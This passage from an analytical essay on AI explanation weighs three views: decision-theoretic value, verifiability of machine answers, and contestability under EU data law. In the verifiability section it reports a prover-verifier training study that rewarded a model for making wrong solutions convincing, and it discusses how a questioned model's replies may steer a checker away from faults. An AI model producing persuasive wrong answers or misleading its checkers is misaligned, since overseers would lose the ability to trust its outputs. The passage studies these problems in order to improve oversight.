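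Kenny and colleagues treat teaching as one of five purposes of explanation, and measure it separately from whether a person and a machine make good decisions together. Teaching matters most to people who will work with the same machine for years, such as the operators of the steel mill, and to those who must carry on without it when it fails. A doctor with one difficult patient tonight may have no time for a lesson, and the knowledge that makes the machine worth consulting may be too much for anyone to learn.

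## The view that an explanation is worth the better decisions it brings

For a decision theorist, an explanation is worth the improvement it brings to someone's decisions. A doctor may learn nothing lasting from a program's explanation and still treat tonight's patient better because of it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman set out this view in detail in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025, revised 2026). They object that researchers usually judge explanations by their faithfulness, or by whether users say they understand them, without specifying what anyone should then be able to do better. Experiments that do measure decisions have had disappointing results overall, but it is often unclear whether the explanations were poor or the task left little room for improvement.

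### What a signal is worth

They first define the decision by listing the actions open to the decision-maker, the possible states of the world that matter but that the decision-maker cannot yet see, and the payoff of each action in each state. The calculation also needs the signal, which is whatever information the decision-maker receives before acting, and the probability of each state.

Their main example is a doctor who must decide whether to order a biopsy. The payoffs are:

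| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 1 | 0 |
| No biopsy | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose 30 per cent of such patients have the disease. With nothing else to go on, the doctor can expect 0.3 from a biopsy and 0.5 from doing without, so the best policy is never to order one. Now suppose a test comes back positive for 30 per cent of patients, and 80 per cent of those patients have the disease. A biopsy after a positive result has an expected payoff of 0.8, so the doctor should order it. Fewer than 9 per cent of the patients with a negative result have the disease, so the doctor should leave them alone. The average payoff is now

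0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59

The test is therefore worth 0.59 − 0.5 = 0.09. Even a perfect test would be worth only 0.15. In general, the value of a signal is the expected payoff of the best decisions someone could make with it, minus the expected payoff of the best decision without it.

On this account, a signal has value only if it changes what the doctor does. If a positive result raised the probability of disease from 30 to just 45 per cent, the doctor would still order no biopsies, so the test would be worth nothing for this decision, even though the doctor would have learned something true about the patient.

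### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three quantities:

- The theoretical value is the most that anyone could gain from the information about each case. It is the expected payoff of an ideal reasoner who sees that information, minus the expected payoff of the best fixed action for all cases.
- The human-complementary value is the part of this gain that people's own judgement does not already capture. It is the expected payoff of an ideal reasoner who sees both people's unaided decisions and the information about each case, minus that of an ideal reasoner who sees only the decisions.
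- The behavioural value is the causal effect of showing people the explanation. It is their average payoff with the explanation minus their average payoff without it, which researchers would normally measure in a randomised experiment.

Suppose the test in the biopsy example reveals everything anyone could learn from the patient's records, so the theoretical value is 0.09. Without help, doctors order biopsies for 20 per cent of patients, 75 per cent of whom have the disease. Their average payoff is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.55, and an ideal reasoner who saw only their decisions could do no better. If their decisions rest on the same records, the human-complementary value is 0.59 − 0.55 = 0.04. If an explanation then raises the doctors' average payoff to 0.57, its behavioural value is 0.02, half the human-complementary value.

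Guo and colleagues recommend estimating the theoretical and human-complementary values before recruiting anyone for an experiment. A trial cannot show that an explanation helps if there is almost nothing to gain on the task. The behavioural value can be negative, since an explanation may make people's decisions worse. It can also exceed the theoretical value if people decide badly without the explanation. Doctors who ordered biopsies for everyone would average 0.3, so an explanation that merely persuaded them to order none would have a behavioural value of 0.2.

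The human-complementary value is calculated as if an ideal reasoner were interpreting people's decisions as evidence. Doctors who ordered biopsies for exactly the wrong patients would therefore have a human-complementary value of zero, even though they would need the most help, because an ideal reasoner could reverse their decisions. A low value shows that people's decisions already reflect the information in some form, but not that people use it well.

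### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed only from a model's inputs and prediction cannot improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who already has both, because the reasoner could work out the explanation unaided. The explanation cannot do any harm either, because the reasoner can ignore it. By the same argument, the prediction itself does not help an ideal reasoner who sees all of the model's inputs.

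The proof relies on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. A signal is a "garbling" of another if someone could produce it from the other, perhaps by adding noise. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) explains that a garbled signal cannot raise the expected payoff in any decision problem. The theoretical value is therefore the same for every explanation of this kind. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, stresses that the ceiling depends on the task, not the method of explanation.

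This result depends on strong assumptions, so it does not prove that explanations are useless. The ideal reasoner sees every input, knows how often each combination of inputs goes with each outcome, and calculates without effort or error. A doctor who has read only a summary of an X-ray lacks some of the inputs, and so may learn something new from the prediction and its explanation. The result probably depends most on the assumption about knowledge. A doctor may see the whole image and still not know what a faint shadow implies, whereas the model has learned this from thousands of other patients.

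Guo and colleagues describe two imperfect reasoners who could gain from an explanation. The first sees the inputs only in blurred form, and may find it easier to relate the explanation to the disease than to do the same with the raw image. The second has accurate beliefs but sometimes chooses the wrong action, for instance because they are short of time. They could compare the explanation with their own understanding of the disease, judge from the match how likely the prediction is to be right, and rely on it accordingly.

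Someone who doesn't know how the inputs relate to the outcome has no basis for such a comparison. An explanation could help this person only by giving direct information about the outcome, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such probabilities as explainable AI.

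### Chest X-rays and network internals

Guo and colleagues estimated the theoretical value of the biopsy decision from a large collection of chest X-rays and hospital records. The disease was cardiac dysfunction, which they identified from blood tests, and the payoff for no biopsy was 0.5. The theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline payoff, so explanations have some room to help on this task.

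To make the estimate, the researchers sorted similar X-rays into groups. No two X-rays are identical, so treating each one as a separate signal would have made every image seem to reveal its patient's condition with certainty. They chose the grouping with the highest payoff among those whose payoffs in two separate parts of the data differed by less than 0.01. The figure of 0.12 is thus the value of knowing which group an X-ray belongs to, and a radiologist, who sees the whole image, might do better than this "ceiling". Guo and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend that experiments show people the grouped signals too, but that would be a strange way to test radiologists, because they normally work from the whole image.

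They then compared four types of explanation for the same predictions: SHAP, LIME, the most similar patient with the same prediction, and the most similar patient with a different prediction. For each type, they asked how much an ideal reasoner could gain from the explanation alone, without seeing the patient's X-ray. The similar patients were worth more than the feature attributions, but all four were worth much less than 0.12, so a doctor would still need the X-ray for most of the useful information. Guo and colleagues warn that this ranking may not hold in practice, because an attribution that draws a doctor's eye to the right part of an image may help a great deal, even if it would be nearly useless without the image.

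No doctors made decisions for this analysis. The "human" decisions came from a rule-based program that used labels taken from radiologists' reports.

Guo and colleagues also applied the framework to data from two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether reviews were genuine or deceptive, and in the other, whether reviews were positive or negative. The explanations in the first experiment included heat maps that highlighted either the ten words the model weighted most or ten random words. If the random highlights helped just as much, people could not have benefited from knowing which words the model weighted most.

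In another application, Guo and colleagues trained one language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. An auditor had to decide which kind of model had produced a given text. The explanation came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can try to describe in words. The auditor saw descriptions of one to five of the most important features. A language model, Qwen3-14B, both wrote the descriptions and played the auditor, so any measured effect is on Qwen3-14B, not on people.

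The theorem also fits this case poorly. Two networks that differ internally can give the same reply to the same text. If the question is which network replied, a description of the internal activity may tell even an ideal auditor something that the text and the reply do not. The ceiling would then have to include that information.

### Measured effects on people

According to Guo and colleagues, an ideal reasoner who knows a house's age, building material and number of bedrooms can estimate its price with an average error 24.2 percentage points lower than one who knows only the general distribution of prices. People's own guesses already contain much of this information, so its human-complementary value, the improvement it can add to those guesses, is 9 points.

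Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*, tested explanations on a similar task. They asked 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses from six features, two of which were disguised so that nobody could interpret them. The participants then revised their estimates after seeing a program's prediction. One program used all six features and the other used only the four interpretable ones, but the two were about equally accurate. The six-feature program reduced people's errors by 6.3 percentage points and the four-feature program by 5.7. The intervals around these figures overlap slightly, but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts. A hospital choosing between two equally accurate programs should prefer the one that uses information its doctors don't have.

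In the same experiment, people using the six-feature program reduced their errors by 6.5 points when they saw no explanation and by 5.2 when they saw ordinary SHAP scores, so the behavioural value of ordinary SHAP was about −1.3 points. Other participants saw the SHAP scores along with a display of the features that gave the prediction information missing from people's own guesses, and they reduced their errors by 7.1 points. This combined display clearly did better than ordinary SHAP, but its advantage over no explanation was small enough to be due to chance.

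Information that is valuable in theory may also fail to improve people's decisions. In Guo, Hartline and colleagues' *ComplLLM* (2026), 232 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic, after seeing a recommendation based on one group of annotators. They were right 49.8 per cent of the time with the recommendation alone, 48.2 per cent when they also saw predictions from the model with the highest theoretical value, and 60.9 per cent when they saw short statements of what the recommendation had missed. The statements helped even though people could already read the whole conversation.

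Developers can also train a model to write explanations with a high behavioural value. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, for the task of telling whether a person or an AI wrote a short online post. The explanations were tips about what to look for and contained no verdict. The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from volunteers who had seen tips from ordinary language models, and who were right only 51.3 per cent of the time. They used these decisions to train a simulator that predicts how people will answer, given a post and an explanation. They then trained a language model to write tips, giving it a higher reward when the simulator predicted a higher chance of a correct answer.

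In a randomised experiment with 1,277 new participants, people who saw these tips were right 63.8 per cent of the time, against 50.2 per cent for people who saw only the post. The best alternative, which used a simulator trained on a language model's decisions instead of people's, reached 55.2 per cent. Training the model to write tips that people preferred, or to identify the posts correctly itself, did little to improve people's accuracy. On a second task, guessing an American politician's party from a speech, people were right 61.7 per cent of the time with the method's explanations and 50.7 per cent without an explanation.

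The gain of 13.6 points on the online posts is larger than the 11.1 points in the study of toxic conversations, but it may not reflect better understanding. When an AI had written the post, 81.4 per cent of the new tips pointed to features that suggest AI authorship, compared with under 40 per cent for each of the alternatives. The tips may have worked partly by hinting at the answer, and people who follow such hints will also follow the wrong ones. Behavioural value does not distinguish a reader who understood the evidence from one who followed a hint. It also does not distinguish a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one that leads to the same decisions, which is why Rudin would not accept it as a sufficient test.

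### Disputed payoffs and missing truth

All these calculations depend on the payoffs, which people may disagree about. Suppose a biopsy is so dangerous that going without one is worth 0.9 instead of 0.5. The doctor would then never order a biopsy, even after a positive test, so the test would be worth nothing. The test would also be worth nothing if missing the disease were so bad that going without a biopsy was worth only 0.05, because the doctor would then order one for everybody. Doctors may also judge the payoffs differently for different patients, for example by considering a missed disease worse in a young patient than in an old one.

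Guo and colleagues reply that people can sometimes rank signals without agreeing on payoffs. Blackwell called one signal more informative than another if it is worth at least as much under every possible set of payoffs. When there are only two states, it is enough to check one simple payoff rule for each threshold at which a decision-maker might switch actions. If one explanation does better at every threshold, people can choose it without settling the dispute about payoffs. Often, though, each explanation will do better at some thresholds.

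They also suggest reporting the lowest theoretical value across all thresholds. Taken literally, this is not much use, because the lowest value is always zero. For example, someone who would order a biopsy at any risk above zero has nothing to gain from a test. A hospital would have to limit the calculation to thresholds its doctors would defend.

Researchers also need cases in which they know the true state, and these can be hard to get. In the biopsy example, nobody observes the state when the doctor orders no biopsy. Guo and colleagues could use blood tests instead, but a bank has no such substitute for the applicants it refused. It could find out, at some cost, by lending to a small random sample of them. In the study of toxic conversations, the "truth" was the annotators' majority verdict, so a participant who disagreed with it for a good reason counted as wrong.

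Even complete records can mislead if earlier decisions shaped the outcomes, as with asthma in the pneumonia records. Avoiding this would require payoffs based on what happens to patients under each treatment, which those records did not show. Guo and colleagues concede that past data or a single measure of payoff may not suit some decisions, such as whether to invest in an unusual start-up.

### Reasons that improve no decision

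Some readers of Hullman's blog post thought an explanation could be valuable for other reasons. One pointed out that a radiologist who is responsible for the consequences may refuse to use a black box, however accurate it is. An explanation that let the radiologist review the machine's decision could lead more radiologists to use such tools, even if it made each decision slightly worse. A decision theorist can account for this by comparing radiologists who use the machine with its explanations to those who work alone.

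Another reader imagined an AI counsellor that correctly advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If she learns that the prediction is based on the department's mistreatment of women, she may enrol out of indignation. The explanation has then made her decision worse as measured by expected regret, but she may reasonably care about more than regret. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where researchers have specified the decision problem wrongly. This answers the example fairly well, because the payoffs left out something that mattered to the student, which she learned from the explanation.

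This view is weaker when no decision remains. A rejected loan applicant who will never apply again, and who has no grounds for appeal, cannot use the bank's reasons to make a better decision. By the decision-theoretic measure, those reasons are worth nothing to the applicant, yet many people would say that the bank still owes the applicant an explanation. One could add a payoff for receiving a reason, but setting its size would require first deciding how much the applicant is owed.

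## The view that an explanation must let the person check the answer

Decision theorists can measure how much an explanation improves people's decisions, but their measure does not show what kind of explanation will improve them. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that when a machine advises and a person decides, an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the machine's recommendation. Fok and Weld add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

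### Mazes and forecasts

Suppose a machine reports that a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, anyone who doubts this has to solve the maze. If the machine also draws its path, they only have to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to computer science problems whose solutions may take a very long search to find but are quick to check.

Suppose a machine predicts that a prisoner will be arrested again within two years of release, and a feature attribution gives most of the weight to age and earlier offences. A judge can confirm both facts and still not know whether the prediction is right, because it depends on events that have not happened yet. A better explanation would not change this. Similarly, a loan officer can check an applicant's debts against the bank's records and still not know whether the applicant will repay. The officer should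 check them anyway, since a wrong figure would be a good reason to distrust the machine's answer.

The same kind of explanation may let a person check the answer in one task but not in another. If a machine answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can check the answer from that sentence alone. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise in the opening lines, the reader still has to read the whole review, because the reviewer may call the film terrible at the end.

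Checking an explanation can show that the machine's argument is bad without showing that its answer is wrong. If the machine's path out of a maze runs through a wall, the maze may still have a way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a valid path to one of them does little to answer it. Fok and Weld expect people would do better if they saw the shortest path to each exit, but people would still have to trust that no shorter path existed.

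Where people can check answers easily, even an inaccurate machine is useful. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person working alone identifies 80 per cent of images correctly and a machine only 10 per cent, but the machine's explanations always let the person tell when it is right. The person accepts those answers and identifies the rest alone, getting 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 per cent right.

Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments and ask whether people given explanations did better than both people alone and the machine alone. They did in all five tasks where Fok and Weld judge that the explanation allowed verification. They did in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw just the machine's answer and its confidence also did better than both. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known,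 and they treat verifiability as a matter of degree, so they could easily have judged an explanation verifiable because it had helped. The tips about AI-written posts are hard to reconcile with the thesis, since they made people more accurate although no tip could confirm who had written a post. One could reply that the tips allowed a little verification, but if every helpful explanation counts as partly verifiable, no result could disprove the thesis. A fair test has to set the difficulty of the check in advance.

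### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran such a test with 731 people in five experiments. A simulated AI recommended one of four possible exits from each maze. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people who worked alone. Some participants also saw the AI's path, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

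A highlighted path made no clear difference on small and medium mazes. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. This advantage disappeared when the AI gave its path in words ("left, up, right"), although the words contained the same information as the highlighted path. In a small exploratory experiment, the highlighting changed colour where the path crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

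People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last experiment, participants could earn 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's answer, or less if they also saw its path. They gave up about 17 more credits for the path on a medium maze than on a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people overrely on AI partly by choice, weighing the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If so, a hospital should not expect radiologists to make a five-minute check when it gives them two minutes per image.

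These experiments support the thesis better than the list of 29 tasks does, because the researchers varied how much effort the check took. But the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations, since every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, such as a path crossing a wall. SHAP scores don't show a comparable flaw when the answer is wrong. The result with the coloured path is also less useful than it looks, because a program that can change the colour where its path crosses a wall has already detected the mistake and could withhold the answer.

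### Questioning a stronger machine

Many arguments are too long for anyone to check in full. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe how a person with limited time could question a language model and decide whether to accept its claim. They start from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it does not trust. They replace the classical theory's verifier, a program assumed never to make mistakes, with a person who sometimes makes them.

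In the main example, a language model has drawn up a conference schedule and described it as free of conflicts. Before asking the model anything, the organiser lists every requirement: each session must suit its speakers and its room, and overlapping sessions must not share a speaker or a room. The organiser then picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, checking that pair exposes the conflict whatever the model's reply.

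A check counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, whatever the machine answers. Suppose an organiser checks a machine's schedule against one requirement drawn at random from a list of 100. If the schedule breaks at least one requirement, the draw has at least a 1 in 100 chance of finding a broken one. The organiser may also ask about anything that looks suspicious, but those questions have no guaranteed chance of finding a fault, because the machine's earlier replies may have steered the organiser away from it.

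Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, a botched check lets anything through. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

p = 1 − c(1 − q)

The person keeps a score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/p, where p is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes the check. A failed check ends the review with a rejection. Someone who will tolerate a 5 per cent risk of accepting a false claim accepts only when the score reaches 1/0.05, or 20. If the claim is false, the score cannot grow on average, because it rises by a factor of 1/p with probability at most p and otherwise falls to zero. A score that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The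 bound holds even if the machine adapts its answers to everything the person has asked.

A true claim can also fail, because in every round the machine must answer adequately and the person must carry out the check correctly. If these have probabilities of at least a and c, a true claim survives n rounds with probability at least (ac)ⁿ, a bound that shrinks as n grows. Each further check therefore adds protection against false claims but gives a true one another chance to fail. Sometimes no number of checks keeps both risks low enough. With 100 requirements and c = 0.9, the organiser would need 332 passed checks to reach a score of 20, and would do better to go through the whole list once.

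### How many entries to check

Suppose a language model has compiled a long report from patients' records, and an auditor wants to reject it if at least 10 per cent of its entries are wrong. The auditor picks entries at random and compares each with the original record. If the auditor never misses a wrong entry, a report that should be rejected passes each check with a probability of at most 0.9. The probability that it passes every check is at most 5.2 per cent after 28 checks (0.9²⁸) and 4.7 per cent after 29. So 29 checks bring the risk of accepting a bad report below 5 per cent, however long the report is.

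If the auditor wrongly rejects 1 per cent of sound entries, an error-free report passes all 29 checks with a probability of 0.99²⁹, or about 75 per cent, so the auditor rejects about a quarter of error-free reports. If the auditor also recognises only nine in ten bad entries, p rises to 0.91. The auditor then needs 32 checks, and an error-free report passes them all about 72 per cent of the time.

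Sampling is much less reliable when a single error matters, such as one lethal dose among 1,000 prescriptions. A sample of 29 has only a 2.9 per cent chance of including it. For a 95 per cent chance, the auditor must check 950 different entries, and with the same 1 per cent rate of false alarms, a perfect report would pass only about one time in 14,000. The auditor could recheck any entry that fails before rejecting the report. If the second check were independent and equally accurate, a perfect report would pass about 91 per cent of the time. But a confusing record may mislead the auditor twice, and the second check may also clear a bad entry.

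Random checks are therefore good at finding common faults and poor at finding rare ones, unless the task has a test in which a single error affects the whole result. Medicine and lending have few such tests, but multiplying two large tables of numbers (matrices) has one. The verifier picks a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies it by the second table, and then multiplies the result by the first. Multiplying the original list by the machine's product should give the same answer. If even one number in the product is wrong, the two answers differ at least half the time, so five tests, each with a new random list, have at most a 1 in 32 chance of missing the error.

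Zhang and colleagues have not tested their protocol with people, so they do not know whether people could carry it out reliably. They also warn that dividing a review into small checks helps only if each is much easier than checking everything at once. In their matrix example, five small checks beat one full check, but the result depends on an assumed figure for mental effort. When they halve the effort assumed for the full check, it also meets both targets.

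In simulations, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 without any prescribed checks. On a set of difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 67 per cent of Sonnet's correct first answers unchanged and 15 per cent of its wrong ones. On a harder set, it accepted 25 per cent of the correct answers and 32 per cent of the wrong ones. These models are no longer the best available, but people could fail in the same way. Someone who does not know enough to judge the replies can ask many questions without learning whether the answer is right.

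### Proofs that a computer can check

Some answers in mathematics are extremely hard to find but easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches or squeezes space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in a casual social media post in July 2026. Alpöge had found it with the company's language model Fable 5.

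To confirm the counterexample, one calculates the determinant and finds two different points that the map sends to the same place, which shows that the map has no inverse. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that this is extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short code for this check. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the counterexample with Isabelle, a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

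None of this required anyone to know why the counterexample works. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen tried to explain why. They found simple properties that explain which combinations of variables appear in the formulas, but they could not explain the coefficients.

A proof checker matters more when no short calculation would settle the question. Showing that an algorithm is always fast enough, for example, requires a proof that covers every possible input, because no number of trial runs could establish it. Lean, another proof checker, can confirm such a proof step by step, and a large project aims to put much of mathematics into a form that Lean can check. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in *The Purpose of Proofs*, is unsure what this adds besides certainty. But someone who must rely on a proof too long to check by hand needs that certainty.

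People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. The Jacobian conjecture, for example, is only about number systems of "characteristic zero", such as the real or complex numbers. Suppose someone left out this condition when typing the conjecture into a proof checker. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the formula x + x² has the derivative 1 + 2x, which is always 1, and it sends both 0 and 1 to 0. The checker would correctly accept this formula as a counterexample to the typed statement, but that counterexample would have no bearing on the actual conjecture.

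This mistake is easy to see, but others are harder to notice. In another post, *Respect the P v NP Problem*, Fortnow calls computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, "very messy to formulate technically". Similarly, a checked proof that a bank's software never reads an applicant's postcode would not show that it treats every neighbourhood alike, because the software might use the address of the applicant's branch instead. Proof checking still saves people a lot of work, since they need to examine only the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

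### Training models to write checkable solutions

Most answers people rely on are in ordinary language, which a proof checker cannot read. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train a language model at OpenAI to write solutions that people could check. They used school mathematics problems and gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When they trained the model only to get the right answer, it became more accurate, but the contractors became slower and less accurate at judging its work.

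Kirchner and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to predict which solutions were correct. They rewarded the larger model for convincing the verifier, sometimes with correct solutions and sometimes with wrong ones. After each round, they retrained the verifier on the new attempts to fool it. By the end, the larger model solved many more problems than before this training. When it was trying to be correct, contractors could judge its solutions about as accurately as they had at the start. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that its accuracy was about 60 per cent, against 80 for the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

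In a pilot study, the contractors also found it harder to spot errors in the deliberately wrong solutions as training went on. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot had design flaws, but the result is plausible, since they had rewarded the model for making wrong solutions convincing.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the tax arose because the same text was used both to work out the answer and to justify it. Kim and Lee gave these jobs to two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution to make it easier to check, without changing the answer. During training, the rewriting model loses reward if it makes a wrong answer convincing. The solver alone got 57.0 per cent of problems right, the pair got 56.9 per cent, and a single model trained to do both jobs got 22.3 per cent. This is good evidence that the tax is avoidable, at least with the small, old models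 they used. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. The rewritten solution may also misrepresent how the solver reached its answer, which matters to anyone who wants to predict the solver's next answer.

A solution can read well and still be hard to check. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that each step may make sense while the text skips reasoning that only a stronger model could fill in. It also notes that researchers define legibility inconsistently. Some use it to mean that a weak checker can reject bad answers, and others that a person can read and follow the reasoning.

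### Whether checking is a form of understanding

Someone who follows a path through a maze understands why the answer is right, because the path is the reason. The auditor understands the 29 entries and the odds, but perhaps not the medicine in the report. A mathematician who relies on Lean may understand the theorem but none of the proof. All three can use the machine's output, but each understands less of it than the one before. Checking therefore makes an answer intelligible only in a limited sense, since the person has to understand the claim and what would count as an error, but not how the machine found the answer or, in many cases, why it is true.

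Fortnow also asks whether readers would be satisfied with a Lean-verified proof that P ≠ NP if they could not understand it. (P ≠ NP is the unproved claim that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly.) Such a proof might well satisfy an engineer who only needs to know whether the claim is true, but it would not satisfy a mathematician who hopes to use its ideas in another proof. Similarly, a master could have checked any entry in Thompson's chess table against the entries one move away and still not have learned how to win.

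A reliable check is a good substitute for understanding when a person only has to accept or reject an answer, and it is often a better guide than an explanation that merely sounds right. Michie's two supervisors needed such a check to decide whether to override their system. If the check had shown that the system's action was a malfunction, they would have had to run the plant by hand, and they would have needed to understand the plant to do so.

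## The view that an explanation must let people contest a decision

The organisers, auditors and radiologists who check a machine's answers can decide what happens next, but a rejected loan applicant can only object. European data protection law treats explanations for such people mainly as a means of objecting. The argument behind this is that anyone seriously affected by a decision should be able to challenge it, and they can't do so effectively without knowing its grounds, so whoever makes the decision owes them those grounds. The argument does not depend on whether giving reasons makes decisions more accurate.

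The second premise is hard to deny, since an applicant who knows only that the bank refused can do little more than ask again. The first premise is more open to dispute. One practical defence of it is that the applicant may know something the bank does not, such as that the missed payment on file belongs to a stranger with the same name. This is still an argument about accuracy, and someone who cares only about accuracy could reply that a bank should hear objections only if they correct more mistakes than they cause.

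The other defence does not depend on whether appeals improve decisions. Suppose a bank found that appeals made its decisions slightly worse, because persuasive applicants sometimes talked reviewers out of sound refusals. Most people would probably still object to abolishing appeals, just as they would object if a court stopped telling defendants the charges to make its verdicts slightly more accurate. The argument does not establish how much accuracy is worth giving up for a right of appeal.

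This view partly answers the decision theorists' argument that reasons are useless to an applicant who has no decision left to make. Applicants may still have to decide whether to appeal, and they usually cannot tell whether they have grounds until they have seen the reasons.

### Two readers with different needs

The person subject to a decision reads the explanation after the decision is made, usually about a single case and often without any training. The explanation comes from the organisation they may want to challenge, and that organisation has an interest in making the decision look sound. The person needs a true account of which facts about them counted and how.

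The decision-maker reads the explanation before deciding and will see many more cases. A loan officer wants to know when the model tends to be wrong, whether this applicant resembles the people in its training data, and whether any data were missing. The officer cannot tell whether the model's answer was right from the fact that an extra 4,000 euros of income would have changed it. A study of the model's accuracy on 50,000 past borrowers may help the officer a good deal, but it gives the applicant nothing to dispute.

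An applicant who appeals needs an explanation that lets them contest the decision, and the person who hears the appeal needs to understand the model well enough to tell whether the objection should change the result.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading European case on what the subject of a decision can demand is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing 10 euros a month because a credit agency's automated assessment had found her not creditworthy enough. The agency is now named Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

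CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency argued in court that its method was a trade secret, and lost in 2019. By then it had told CK little more than that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying the agency had done enough, although the agency had sent her nothing further since losing.

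When CK challenged this refusal, the administrative court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert listed CK's personal data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to add a list of scores it had produced by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check this information. The court had reason to want a check, because the information CK had received showed a very good credit standing, yet the agency had actually profiled her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

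The case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice compared the word "meaningful" across the EU's languages and found that some versions stress usefulness or relevance, and others importance. The English and German words can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the right's main purpose, which is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. People can't do this properly unless they understand the reasons for the decision.

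The judges concluded that CK could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the agency used, however complex its method. The words "actually applied" also rule out a plausible but unfaithful account. If the agency's real profile differed from the result it had given her, it had to explain the difference.

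The Court of Justice suggested that a counterfactual explanation could meet the standard, but did not require one. The Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

The Court of Justice held that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal its trade secrets, or other people's data, must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow this.

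CK therefore depends on others to find out whether an explanation is true. She noticed that something was wrong because she was refused despite a good score. If a false explanation had fitted the refusal, she would have had no such clue, and she could hardly have tested it without the formula and other people's scores. An authority that had seen the protected material could test it, but only if somebody first brought it a dispute.

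### One refused loan

Suppose a bank's program scores loan applicants automatically and approves anyone with at least 600 points. It gives one applicant 570 and refuses the loan. It used four pieces of data, and changing any one of them alone would have had the following effect:

| Data on file | Changed to | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income of €24,000 | €28,000 | 602 | Approved |
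| One missed payment | None | 610 | Approved |
| Debts of €9,000 | €6,000 | 585 | Refused |
| Postcode | Neighbouring postcode | 605 | Approved |

The bank could send the applicant the program's formula, with its hundreds of coefficients. The formula would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but it would fail the test in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* because hardly any applicant could understand it. A letter saying that the bank had considered the applicant's financial and personal circumstances equally would also fail, because CK received the same kind of statement.

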